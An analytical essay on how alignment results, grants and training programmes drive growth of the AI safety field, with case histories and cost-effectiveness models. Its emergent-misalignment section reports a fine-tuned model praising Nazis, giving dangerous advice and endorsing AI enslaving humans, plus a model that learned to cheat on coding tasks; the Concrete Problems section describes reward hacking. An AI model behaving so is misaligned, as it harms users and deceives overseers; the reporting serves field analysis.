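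Stony Brook University's *Study shows success breeds success* reports that bigger head starts in general failed to produce bigger results. For example, giving a project twice as much money did not double its later success. This matters for models of compounding growth, in which twice as many recruits usually bring in twice as many more. In these experiments, the first sign of support had most of the effect. If alignment is similar, the first result to show outsiders that a subject is respectable may have a large effect, while the tenth adds little.

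The size of the effect also depends on what people are asked to do. The team's first test with online petitions, which used 200 petitions, found no significant effect of adding signatures. Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues repeated the test in *Success breeds success in collective political behavior* (2016), using 400 petitions that were more closely matched. This time, the more signatures they added, the more other people signed, but the effect was small.

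A false sign of failure may hurt a piece of work less than a false sign of success helps it. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes an experiment in which researchers randomly gave more than 100,000 online comments an initial up vote, down vote or no vote. An initial up vote attracted more up votes, while an initial down vote attracted more votes of both kinds and left comments no worse off on balance than those given no vote. But readers could judge a comment for themselves in a few seconds, and a student who hears that an alignment method has failed would need much longer to check.

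All of these experiments involved small, quick decisions. Giving $20 to a project because others have done so is a different kind of choice from changing career. The experiments show that popular things can become more popular without being better, but they don't provide a growth rate that an evaluator could use for a research field.

### Applicants on either side of a funding line

The best evidence about careers comes from people who narrowly won or missed a grant. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) uses records from the main Dutch grant programme for young scientists. (The Matthew effect, named after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew, is the tendency for people who already have recognition to receive more of it.) Committees ranked the applicants and funded everyone above a line. The one or two applicants on either side of the line had almost the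 same scores, so luck largely decided which of them received the €250,000 early-career grant.

| Later outcome | Just above the line | Just below the line |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 59% | 40% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 26% | 10% |
| Full professor by 2018 | 28% | 19% |

Over the next eight years, the narrow winners also received about €180,000 more in other grants than the narrow losers. The winners did not publish more papers or receive more citations, so their advantage in later competitions did not come from any measurable improvement in their research. The first grant may have impressed reviewers, or the winners may have had more time to write a good proposal.

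Some of the gap arose because fewer of the losers applied for a mid-career grant. Of the people who did apply, about 44% of the earlier winners and 25% of the earlier losers got one. If the losers had applied as often as the winners, with the same 25% success rate, about 15% of them would have won one instead of 10%. By this estimate, applying less often accounts for 5 of the 16 percentage points between the groups. With the winners' success rate instead, the figure is about 8 points. Most of the losers had stayed in academia and in the country.

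A newer and much larger study found a weaker effect. The Research on Research Institute's *Largest study of its kind shows that the 'Matthew effect' in science* describes an analysis of more than 100,000 applications to 14 programmes run by six funders. People who won early funding were again more likely to win it later, mainly because they applied more often. The study found little sign that reviewers favoured them. Among applicants close to the funding line, 20% of early winners received a later grant, compared with 18% of the others. This difference is far smaller than the Dutch one and could be due to chance.

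The Dutch effect may have been large because young Dutch scientists depended heavily on a single programme, so losing there mattered more. Alignment researchers also have few funders. If that dependence explains the effect, an early grant or rejection from a major alignment funder could have lasting consequences for a career, even when the decision was nearly random.

But a foundation should not count the €180,000 as money that its early grant brought into the field. The figure is the difference between a winner and a rejected applicant, who may have given up because of the rejection. The later competitions also had limited budgets, so most of what the winners gained would otherwise have gone to other applicants.

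Funders could respond to these results cheaply by telling unsuccessful applicants how close they came. Bol and colleagues recommend this so that good candidates don't wrongly conclude they have no chance. Vincent Traag, who led the larger study, also suggests temporary funding for people who narrowly miss out. A training programme such as MATS, which turns away many strong applicants, could do the same. Keeping a good candidate who was about to give up adds a researcher to the field, and it may cost less than attracting a new one.

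### Subfields that collapse

Growth driven by attention can also reverse. In *Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse*, Kang, Danziger and colleagues (2023) followed 28,504 narrow areas of biomedicine, containing nearly 1.9 million papers, up to 2019. They counted an area as having collapsed if its citations dropped more sharply over two years than in 99.5% of observed cases. By this measure, 4,480 areas collapsed at some point. That number depends largely on the definition, so the more useful finding is that limited diffusion of an area's knowledge forecasts its collapse.

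The team used collaboration records to measure how distant the authors citing an area were from those who wrote its papers. Areas cited mostly by close colleagues were more likely to collapse. Moving from one standard deviation above the average distance to one below it raised the odds of a collapse by 74% (95% confidence interval 44% to 111%), after adjusting for factors including the area's size, growth and retractions. The distance between the citing papers' subjects and the area's own mattered less.

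Their main example is research on regenerating the heart. In 2002 the cardiologist Piero Anversa and colleagues published evidence that heart muscle contains stem cells that might repair it. Citations of the work rose steeply for five years but came mainly from a close circle of researchers. Other laboratories could not reproduce the work, and journals eventually retracted more than 30 papers. An early paper on cancer immunotherapy, published in 2000, attracted attention much more slowly but reached more distant groups of researchers. It helped lead to a new kind of treatment and a Nobel Prize in 2018.

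Kang and colleagues also found that collapse was more common in areas where star scientists had written a large share of the papers. People who published in an area shortly before it collapsed wrote fewer papers over the next five and ten years than people who had published in it earlier. The collapse might have damaged their careers, or less productive researchers might be more likely to join a subject late, when it is fashionable.

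Funders were slow to react. New grants peaked before the collapse and then fell only gradually, and papers in more than 80% of the collapsed areas acknowledged new grants afterwards. A funder that judged such an area by its recent grants would have thought it healthy even after other scientists had lost interest.

The warning sign is hard to use in alignment because the field is small and many of its researchers know each other. Most alignment topics would probably show it, whether or not their results were sound. A more informative check would be whether people with no connection to the original team, such as academic security researchers or engineers at a rival company, have used a result for their own purposes. Their interest would be better evidence of lasting growth than the same number of citations from the team's friends.

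### Applying these findings to alignment

Suppose an alignment topic would normally attract 40 new researchers in a given year. If it gained as large a lead as prizewinning topics had after ten years, it would attract about 15 more. If 46% of these were new to research, as in the prize data, about 7 would be starting out and 8 would be moving from other subjects. Those 8 would be a gain for alignment if they came from elsewhere in computer science, but not if they came from another alignment topic. This rough estimate assumes that the prize caused the whole lead and that the extra entrants resembled the others.

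Outside interest can easily hide an effect of this size. 80,000 Hours estimates that the number of people working on risks from advanced AI has grown by roughly 50% a year. At that rate, a lead of 37% equals about nine months of growth, and the leads that prizewinning topics had after five years equal five to eight months. The release of a popular chatbot could bring in more people than that, and more to some topics than others. The prize study could average out such disturbances over thousands of topics, but alignment has too few topics for this, and nobody can say which of them would otherwise have grown at similar rates.

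The finding that prizes did not change funding is also unlikely to hold in alignment. The NIH divides its money among thousands of topics, and one prize is a minor event for it. In alignment, a result that convinces a single large foundation could noticeably change the whole field's funding. The field-building effect would then be larger than in biomedicine, but it would also depend more on the judgment of a few people. If the result later failed, the foundation might also stop funding similar work.

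None of these studies measured how valuable the newcomers' work was. Papers on prizewinning topics received about 8% more citations each than papers on matched topics after ten years. This is weak evidence that quality held up, because a topic with more researchers also has more people to cite each paper. Applicants who narrowly won Dutch grants had better careers than those who narrowly missed out, but they did not produce more or better-cited research, so outsiders could easily have mistaken their career success for research progress.

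Biomedical researchers can partly check this by seeing whether a discovery reaches patients. Kang and colleagues found that work in areas that later collapsed was less likely to lead to clinical applications, even though it was cited unusually often at first. The nearest equivalent in alignment would be evidence that developers adopted methods produced by newcomers and that these methods made their systems safer. Counts of papers, citations and entrants don't show this, so an evaluator has to look at how people used particular results.

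## What the histories of particular alignment results show

The number of AI safety papers rose sevenfold in the two years after 2023, so every alignment result published in 2023 came before that growth, whether or not it contributed. Timing alone is therefore poor evidence that a result helped the field grow. Better evidence is people's accounts of what a result led them to do, or later papers that explicitly build on it.

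### How large the field is now

McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimated that the equivalent of 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety, and 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The figures for 2022 were 300 and 100, so the total grew by about 40% a year. A curve fitted to technical staff numbers since 2010 gave only 21% a year, but the data used each organisation's present staff count for every year it had existed, which overstates the field's early size and understates its growth.

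The 2025 total may be too low. McAleese guessed staff numbers from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. A commenter noticed that the new estimates for earlier years were consistently higher than the old ones, and inferred that the true current figure could be 50% to 100% higher, or 900 to 1,200 technical researchers.

Papers have grown much faster than staff. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to classify every paper accepted at three leading machine learning conferences, from its title and abstract:

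| Year | Safety papers | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (two conferences) | 999 | 8.3% |

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) found a similar rise across ten conferences, from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. The two counts include three of the same conferences and use similar methods, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

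The sharpest rise came in 2024, the first year when all three conferences had submission deadlines after ChatGPT's release. Much of the growth came from outside the established field. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with only 150 of the 954 papers checked in 2026. The method misses some links.

Funding is rising quickly too. The *AI safety funder bulletin* puts AI safety grants by Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, at about $400 million in 2025 and an expected $1 billion in 2026. Its figures for all funders add up to roughly $540 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2026. Many of these figures are guesses, and the same money can be counted twice when one funder passes it to another.

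Much more may come from the shareholders of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and listed on the stock market in November 2026. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, valued the company's charitable fund, its employees' pledges and its matching gifts at about $144 billion in total, at the share price of 23 November. The seven founders have also pledged 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, but the pledges are not binding and the founders have not decided who will receive the money. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. AI safety will also have to compete with other causes, and some charities in global health and animal welfare are already preparing for the money (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*).

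*AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) is one attempt to estimate AI safety's share. In its scenario model, annual funding rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, of which the field could at first use only $0.92 billion responsibly. The 2027 figure is less than a quarter of the bulletin's forecast for 2026, so the model's exact numbers deserve little weight. But if even a small part of this money arrives, a result published in 2027 will appear to have attracted a lot of funding that actually came from a rise in share prices.

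### Concrete Problems in AI Safety

In June 2016 six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". The paper offered no new method. It described five problems that machine learning researchers could start on with existing systems, and illustrated them with a cleaning robot:

- side effects, as when the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route
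- reward hacking, as when it covers up a mess instead of cleaning it
- scalable oversight, or learning the right behaviour when people can check only a little of the work
- safe exploration, so that it never tries putting a wet mop in an electrical socket
- distributional shift, as when habits learned in an office are dangerous in a factory

In 2017 a team at DeepMind took up the list and released "AI Safety Gridworlds", a set of simple test environments that covered several of the same problems. This is good evidence that the paper helped organise research, but the team already worked on safety, so it doesn't show that the paper drew them into the field. There was also no quick wave of papers at the main conferences, which accepted only nine safety papers in 2019. That count may miss some of the paper's influence, because the classifier put work on the reliability of ordinary systems, which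 often includes research on distributional shift, in a separate category.

Several of the people who wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" later became leading figures in the field. Dario Amodei co-founded Anthropic, Chris Olah led its interpretability research, and Paul Christiano developed methods of learning from human feedback. It would be a mistake to credit the paper with these careers, because they wrote it out of an existing concern for the subject and would probably have kept working on it anyway.

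There were many other causes at the time. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, distributed about $7 million to 37 AI safety projects, mostly with money from Elon Musk. OpenAI opened that December, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded a safety research centre at Berkeley in 2016. In an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, chief executive Alexander Berger attributed Coefficient Giving's early interest to a philosophical argument and did not mention a technical result. He said that about ten years earlier it had been persuaded that even a low probability of a very large outcome justified attention.

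Something similar would probably have appeared without "Concrete Problems". MIRI published its own agenda for aligning machine learning systems a month later, which included some of the same problems. But MIRI had little standing among machine learning researchers, while "Concrete Problems" came from researchers at some of the best-known institutions in the field. If credible research was the main shortage, as Cotton-Barratt thought in 2015, the paper may have made safety respectable a year or two sooner, though this is a plausible guess with little testimony to support it.

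### Early mechanistic interpretability

From 2020, Olah and colleagues at OpenAI published a series of articles on the inner workings of an image recognition model. They found neurons that respond to curves, and traced how the model combines detectors for windows and wheels into a detector for cars. Olah's team at Anthropic then extended the approach to language models and described "induction heads", components that continue a sequence from earlier in the text when it starts again.

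Interpretability has since grown a great deal. It accounts for 657 of the 2,328 safety papers in the conference count, more than any other topic. McAleese lists nine groups and companies other than Anthropic that work mainly on it. All nine date from 2022 or later, and together they have about 82 staff.

There is also some testimony, though it does not show that the research brought people into the field. Neel Nanda nearly took a job at the trading firm Jane Street before his internships. He says in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that once he was working on interpretability with Olah, it was "pretty overdetermined" that he would stay in AI safety. So the work seems to have helped keep him in the field and settle his speciality. This may have mattered as much as recruiting him, since he now trains other researchers.

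Research can also contribute to the field's growth less directly. As a student, Gabriel Wu, who now works on alignment at OpenAI, attended REMIX, a short course in mechanistic interpretability that introduced him to researchers in Berkeley. The course could not have existed without the earlier research. But Wu gives much of the credit to the Harvard student group whose members kept reminding him to apply, and without REMIX the group might have sent him to a course on another subject.

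People who know the subject well disagree about why it grew. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, attributes the surge to the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers close to them. In 2024, the researchers Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe offered the more mundane explanation that students needed advisers, funders needed people to fund, and there was free pizza. These explanations do not rule out an effect of the research itself, because grantmakers may have liked the subject because of its early results. An evaluator would have to ask the grantmakers whether this was so.

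Some of the growth also comes from relabelling existing work. Specialists in language processing had studied how language models work internally for years, and they complain in Transformer that newcomers keep rediscovering their methods. The demand for supervisors led some of these specialists to adopt the new name. Without Olah's work, they would still have written their papers, though perhaps with less connection to safety. There would probably still be a large literature on how language models work, but fewer safety researchers would have contributed to it.

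The growth may not last. In late 2025, Google DeepMind scaled back some of its mechanistic interpretability work. If its researchers move to other safety topics, the field keeps the people interpretability attracted, even though the topic shrinks.

### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported that they had further trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes insecure code without telling the user. Surprisingly, the resulting model also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. It praised Nazis, gave dangerous advice and said that AI should enslave humans. On a set of selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned.

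The team compared this model with others to find the cause. Training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The effect therefore depended on both the code and the apparent intention behind it.

The influence of this result is easy to trace because three later papers refer to it. In June 2025, researchers at OpenAI found patterns inside a model that correspond to a "misaligned persona" and control the effect. The same month, a team that included Nanda reproduced the effect in much smaller models, so studying it took less compute. In November, researchers at Anthropic found that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also became misaligned more broadly.

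However, the growth of research on emergent misalignment is mainly evidence of a direct effect. Most of the researchers already worked on safety and would otherwise have studied another safety problem. If that problem was equally important, the growth was displacement. The field gained if emergent misalignment was a better topic, but even then it did not gain any researchers.

It is too early to tell whether the finding attracted many newcomers. The number of safety papers had already more than tripled in 2024, before the finding appeared, and the deadlines for two of the three main conferences of 2025 had passed by the time the team published. McAleese counted staff in September 2025, only seven months after the paper, whereas Open Philanthropy's survey found that people often took two to four years to become seriously involved.

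Someone else would probably have made the discovery before long. The team found it by accident while testing whether models can describe their own behaviour. Many other researchers were training models on narrow tasks, and a 2023 paper had already shown that even harmless training data can weaken a model's safeguards. The team may have brought the discovery forward by some months, which could still be valuable if companies were about to deploy models with this fault.

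### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Some alignment work may have done harm as well as good. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Christiano, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind demonstrated in 2017. In their method, people repeatedly choose the better of two short clips of an AI system's behaviour. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The system then learns by trial and error, receiving higher rewards for behaviour that the reward model predicts people will prefer. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to specify with a formula.

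OpenAI later applied the method to language models. In early 2022 it released InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that followed instructions much better, and in November it released ChatGPT. Alignment training, the category that includes RLHF, is now the second-largest topic among the safety papers, with 457. But companies also use RLHF to make their products more useful, so the number of papers is weak evidence of how many people RLHF drew into safety research.

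In *What just happened?*, Ngo (2026) argues that work done in the name of alignment did a great deal to speed up AI. Richard Ngo worked on safety at DeepMind and later at OpenAI, and he draws on published interviews and his own memories. According to the journalist Karen Hao, Dario Amodei told her in 2019 that OpenAI wanted a language model strong enough to have a meaningful conversation with people about human values. Amodei then led the work on GPT-3, which was far larger than earlier models. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher at OpenAI, recalled that when the models struggled to follow instructions, the team decided to make them stronger.

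Irving then moved to DeepMind, where he helped persuade his colleagues to take large language models seriously. He led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." ChatGPT grew partly out of WebGPT, an OpenAI system that could search the internet. Ngo remembers that several researchers joined that project because they thought it would make models more honest.

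This testimony is much stronger evidence than a coincidence of dates. It shows that safety was one reason people built larger models and chatbots, but not how much later these would have appeared if safety researchers had not been involved.

Christiano had defended the work in "Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research" (2023). He described RLHF as the simplest alignment method with a chance of working, and said researchers needed to get it working before moving on to harder problems, such as supervising AI on tasks that people cannot judge. He also thought the research had done little to speed up AI. In his view, ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had instead trained it to imitate good conversations, and companies would have adopted RLHF anyway as it became more useful.

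Finally, he argued that without RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer, leaving an overhang of easy improvements that nobody had yet made. Progress would have been slower at first, then faster and more abrupt once people realised their mistake, and society would have had less time to adapt.

Ngo finds these arguments unconvincing. He points out that the people who rated InstructGPT's answers preferred a small model trained with RLHF to a version of GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. By his reading, the larger model had already been trained to imitate examples of good answers, so imitation did not work nearly as well as RLHF. He also mentions the chatbot that Microsoft released in its Bing search engine in 2023, which he says was not trained with RLHF and behaved erratically. He objects that the overhang argument can excuse speeding up anything, because there is always some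 other factor that might limit progress later, and that early progress usually leads to more progress.

Neither of his comparisons establishes how much RLHF contributed. As the researcher Beth Barnes observed, OpenAI had trained InstructGPT to please its raters, so their preference for it may exaggerate the improvement. Bing's chatbot differed from ChatGPT in other ways besides RLHF. Even a much worse chatbot might have attracted millions of users in 2022, because few people had ever tried one. But Hassabis's remark makes it hard to believe that RLHF contributed almost nothing.

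The claim that someone else would have done the work is also hard to apply when several teams did it. Safety researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all trained large language models and then applied RLHF. If any one team had refused, the other two would have continued, so each team's counterfactual impact may have been small, but the effect could have been large if all three had refused. The same problem arises in Sempere's example, where ten people each release a dangerous model and none of them makes a difference alone. Christiano could have been right that his own choice in 2017 hardly affected the pace of AI, while Ngo is right that the alignment community as a whole sped it up.

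Ngo says he is not confident that the acceleration was harmful. His main criticism is that people who tend to achieve the opposite of what they intend should not have great power. Subtracting the harm from RLHF's field-building effect would require estimating how many months of progress RLHF added and how much worse off the world was as a result. Nobody has made either estimate convincingly.

### Counting costs and benefits equally broadly

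The same dispute arises over the field as a whole. In the comments on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Oliver Habryka and Asya Bergal proposed that anyone who blames the field's growth for the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic must count its benefits equally broadly. For Habryka, those benefits include a community that people now turn to for ideas on what to do about AI.

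Under this rule, neither critics nor supporters can count effects selectively. A critic who traces the harms through several companies and ten years cannot count only last year's recruits as a benefit. A supporter who credits the field with Anthropic's expected donations must also count the company's part in the race to build more powerful AI. A commenter on Ngo's post described a similar fault as a kind of accounting fraud, in which people take credit for the good effects of their work but treat the bad effects as inevitable.

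Defenders of RLHF must use the same assumption about its role in ChatGPT's success when they assess its harms and its benefits. If ChatGPT succeeded because of RLHF, the method shares responsibility for the investment in AI that followed. It also deserves some credit for the surge in safety papers, because many of the new researchers became interested after ChatGPT appeared. If imitation would have worked just as well, RLHF deserves little of the blame or the credit.

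Bergal and Habryka agree on the rule but disagree about whether the total is positive. Bergal thinks the world would be worse off without the movement, because it would face the same risks with less preparation and not much more time. Habryka finds it "pretty plausible" that the effort has been strongly harmful so far.

A calculation with invented figures shows why. Suppose the field has 1,000 researchers and five years left before AI becomes dangerous, which gives 5,000 researcher-years. Without the movement, AI would have developed more slowly, but there would have been only 200 researchers, who would have needed 25 years to do as much research. The movement therefore did more good than harm unless it brought dangerous AI forward by more than 20 years. Now suppose, counting harms and benefits just as broadly, that general interest in AI would have produced 800 researchers anyway. They would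 have needed only six and a quarter years, so an acceleration of 15 months would cancel out the movement's whole contribution.

The calculation also treats all research years as equally useful. Work done with access to advanced models may be more useful than earlier work, in which case losing time would do more harm. On the other hand, a larger field may have influenced laws and company policies as well as research.

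The rule also leaves open how far to trace effects. An estimate that counts only a programme's own recruits, like the one for BlueDot, is equally consistent and easier to check, but it omits what may be the largest effects.

For someone choosing the next grant, what matters is where new recruits will go, because the companies have already been founded. Bergal expects these recruits to speed up AI development only slightly, because so much other money and talent already goes into it. A commenter from MATS reported that its alumni work in safety roles eight times as often as in roles that make AI more capable.

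Whether that is good enough depends on what the funder is trying to improve. Another commenter imagined 10,000 people making AI more capable, 1,000 working on safety, and a programme that adds 500 to each group. The ratio improves from 10:1 to 7:1, but the capabilities group also grows by 5%. A funder who cares about the balance between the two groups would approve, but one who thinks the speed of AI development is the main danger might not.

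Habryka proposes looking at recruits' incentives as well as their job titles. He is wary of programmes that send people to places that reward them for building more powerful AI, and prefers those that put people in a position to help others understand what is happening. He admits this is only a rough test. By that test, an alignment paper's effect on the growth of the field could be good if its readers joined an independent research group, and bad if they took jobs improving a company's next model.

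## Published estimates and what their assumptions do

Comparing a paper with a training programme or a conference event requires a common unit. In July 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published models that measure field-building programmes in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). The modellers called this early attempt a starting point for discussion.

### The Center for AI Safety's models

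One QARY is a year of full-time research done now by a scientist of average ability in machine learning. The scientist is at peak productivity and works on adversarial robustness, which means making AI models withstand inputs designed to fool them. To value anyone else's research, *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) multiplies seven quantities and adds up the result over 60 years:

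QARYs per participant = ∫₀⁶⁰ (labour × job weight × ability × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI) dt

A programme's benefit is the participants' total QARYs with the programme minus their total without it. Dividing this benefit by the programme's cost in millions of dollars gives QARYs per $1 million.

The simplest case is a social event at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The event cost about $5,200 and drew roughly 310 people. The modellers built the estimate in four steps.

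1. They began with a placeholder. If the event makes each person 1% likely to spend a 60-year career on adversarial robustness instead of something irrelevant to safety, each gains 0.6 QARYs, and the total is about 180.
2. They weighted people by job. A scientist counts as 1, a professor as 10, and an engineer or PhD student as 0.1. There were enough professors for the 310 people to count as about 680 scientists, so the total rises to 400.
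3. They replaced the 1% with an estimate of how the event changed people's research topics. Work on trojans, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger can set off in a model, has a relevance of 10. Work on stopping AI systems from seeking power has a relevance of 100. The average relevance of attendees' research was supposed to rise from 0.206 to 0.257. Over 60 years that comes to about 2,100 QARYs.
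4. They allowed for changes in productivity, for people leaving AI, and for a discount of 20% a year on later research. Together these shrink the 60 years to the equivalent of about 4.3, which leaves 150 QARYs.

That is 29,000 QARYs per $1 million. A companion post, *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, applies the same method to students. The main results are:

| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
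|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS social event | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| NeurIPS workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge (a prize contest) | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Funding a talented scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| University student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Funding a talented PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
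| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship for school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |

The Atlas Fellowship had broader aims than safety research, and the modellers had not discussed its figures with the main organisers.

These are averages, so they don't show what the next dollar would achieve. The modellers also considered a workshop with $75,000 less prize money, which would still produce 250 QARYs. The last $75,000 therefore adds 110 QARYs, or about 1,500 per $1 million, which is less than half the workshop's average. The social event is even harder to expand, because only so many people at a conference might come.

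### Which inputs were measured

The organisers knew roughly what they had spent and how many papers they had received. They made rough counts of the people who stayed at the social for more than five minutes or watched at least one full workshop talk. Most of the other inputs were guesses. The modellers describe most of their assumptions as "imputed second-hand following a short moment of thought" and later adjusted for consistency.

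The weakest input is the change in what people work on. People who knew the programmes guessed which topics participants would choose with and without them, and the Center for AI Safety judged how relevant each topic was. Nobody compared participants' publications before and after the events, and the modellers admit that their method is not robust. They recommend comparing participants' publication records with those of a control group.

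A reader who checked the code was surprised that one social event could raise the relevance of attendees' research by 25%. The rise comes from one line, which works out as (0.2 × 3 + 0.2 × 100) / 400. For the workshop, the modellers multiplied the expected number of papers on a topic by the topic's relevance. If they used the same method for the social, the second term is a one-in-five chance that one person moved to a topic with a relevance of 100. The reader instead took it to mean that about 100 people had each gained 0.2. Without the second term, the social's benefit falls from 150 QARYs to about 4, and its cost-effectiveness from 29,000 to about 840. It would still rank above the prize contest but would fall below the workshop.

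The choice of topic matters just as much for prizes. The modellers imagined a contest like the Trojan Detection Challenge, but on power-seeking and with $15,000 less prize money. They estimated its cost-effectiveness at 9,900, compared with 390 for the Trojan Detection Challenge, mainly because they considered the topic ten times as relevant. They acknowledge that a programme's estimated impact could differ more than a thousandfold between two plausible views about relevance.

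The 20% annual discount rests on the modellers' suggestion that mechanistic interpretability would now have 20% more researchers if it had started a year earlier. This treats an early start as a lasting percentage gain, which is doubtful if growth eventually levels off. Others think later research will be more valuable because researchers will have better models to study. Under the discount, someone who starts in eight years must do six years of research to match one year done today. The discount and the other adjustments in the last step cut all three professional programmes' figures by a factor of about 14, so they hardly affect how those programmes compare with one another. The discount matters much more when a funder is choosing between students and established researchers.

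### What the baseline leaves out

Most of the professional programmes look far better than paying a scientist directly, but the estimates don't count the same effects. A reader asked in the comments on *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* whether the scientist's 84 QARYs included effects such as mentoring other people. According to the reply, the scientist is assumed to have ten times average ability and to work on a topic with a relevance of 10, which gives 100, and discounting and productivity reduce this to 84. The estimate therefore excludes any benefit from people the research attracts and any benefit after the funding ends.

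The estimate for a programme, by contrast, consists almost entirely of changes in what other people do. The comparison therefore favours programmes, because it counts their field-building effects but only the scientist's own labour. Suppose reading the scientist's papers changed each reader's research by about 0.49 QARYs, as much as the social supposedly changed each attendee's. The scientist would then match the Trojan Detection Challenge with 230 readers and the workshop with about 3,200. A well-known paper could easily have that many readers, though 0.49 is probably too high for either reading a paper or attending a social.

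The baseline is generous in other ways, because it assumes that the scientist is exceptionally able and would otherwise have done nothing relevant to safety. A fairer comparison would drop both assumptions and count the research that the scientist's work inspires.

The modellers invited people who disagreed to publish their own models, but few seem to have done so. In the comments on *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* (2025), a reader looking for existing estimates pointed to 2021 work by Nuño Sempere, which predates the QARY models. More recent figures from training programmes mostly count outcomes, such as the 80% of earlier MATS alumni who work in the field. Kidd puts the cost of an additional MATS fellow at $40,800. At that 80% rate, each additional researcher costs $51,000 if none of the fellows would have entered the field otherwise, and $204,000 if 60% would have.

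### Arb Research's assessment of AI Safety Camp

Another published estimate follows what participants actually did. AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into small research teams for a short project. Its organisers paid the consultancy Arb Research $10,000 to assess it. Arb's directors had attended the camp themselves, a conflict of interest that the report discloses. Holton and Yagudin tracked the careers of 101 participants from three past camps and received 24 replies to a survey of everyone who had taken part. They had several ways to estimate how many people the camp had turned into safety researchers:

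| Evidence | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First AI publication came after the camp | 21 of 101 | 20.8% |
| The same, without people who already had relevant research experience | 8 of 101 | 7.9% |
| Survey respondents who called the camp pivotal | 4 of 24 | 16.7% |
| The same four people as a share of all participants | 4 of 249 | 1.6% |

They considered 7.9% the most reasonable figure and settled on a range of 5% to 10%, with 70% confidence. For a camp of about 100 people costing $60,000 to $300,000, this gives a cost of $6,000 to $60,000 per new researcher. Using the highest and lowest shares in the table would widen that range to about $3,000 to $190,000.

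Publication records are better evidence than organisers' guesses, but the study had no comparison group. The camp attracts people already interested in safety, so some of the eight might have published without it. Holton and Yagudin also did not assess the quality of the new researchers' work, and they assumed that the camp did no harm.

Converting the result into QARYs adds more uncertainty. In the comments, Holton assumed that each new researcher would cost $30,000 to recruit and do ten years of quality-adjusted research, which gives 333 QARYs per $1 million. Someone replied that under the Center for AI Safety's 20% discount even an endless career is worth only five years, and that engineers count for a tenth as much as scientists. Holton then allowed 4.5 years per person and counted only half of the recruits, which reduced the figure to about 75. A three-year delay before they start would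 halve it again. Together, these changes in assumptions would reduce the estimate by a factor of almost nine, without any new information about the camp.

A researcher who is cheap to recruit can still be expensive to employ. Holton and Yagudin compare the cost of producing a new researcher, about $40,000, with the cost of funding an existing one for a year, $80,000. If a university or company employs the recruit, the funder who paid for the recruitment gets years of research for $40,000. If the same funder also has to pay the salary, five years of the recruit's work cost $440,000, against $400,000 for an existing researcher. In that case, recruiting is worthwhile only if the recruit is better than the researchers already looking for funding, or if there are too few such researchers.

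### The multiplier argument

Many people who work on recruitment justify it with a simpler calculation. *before you begin*, a guide to starting effective altruism groups, says that recruiting one person as talented and enthusiastic as you may have as much impact as "doubling your entire life's work". Bergal makes the same argument for AI safety in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* and puts the gain at almost a factor of two. She notes that the gain depends on how good your own research would have been and how easy it is to persuade people of similar ability.

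The premises are easier to examine in a formula. If a lifetime of your own research is worth 1, the total with recruiting is

(1 − t) + n × c × q

Here t is the share of your career that you spend recruiting, n is the number of people who join, c is the chance that each would not have done equally useful work anyway, and q is the value of their work compared with yours. If you spend 5% of your career recruiting one person, and c and q are both 1, the total is 1.95. If you spend 10% instead, and c and q are both one half, the total is 1.15, so recruiting still increases it, but by 15% rather than 95%.

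*AI safety undervalues founders*, written by the founder of an organisation that trains researchers, uses the multiplier to argue that the field should give more status to people who build organisations. The number of people MATS places in the field is growing by 25% a year, a rate that would make it six times as large in eight years. The post's target is for the whole field to grow 10 to 100 times as large over that period, and even a tenfold increase would require growth of 33% a year.

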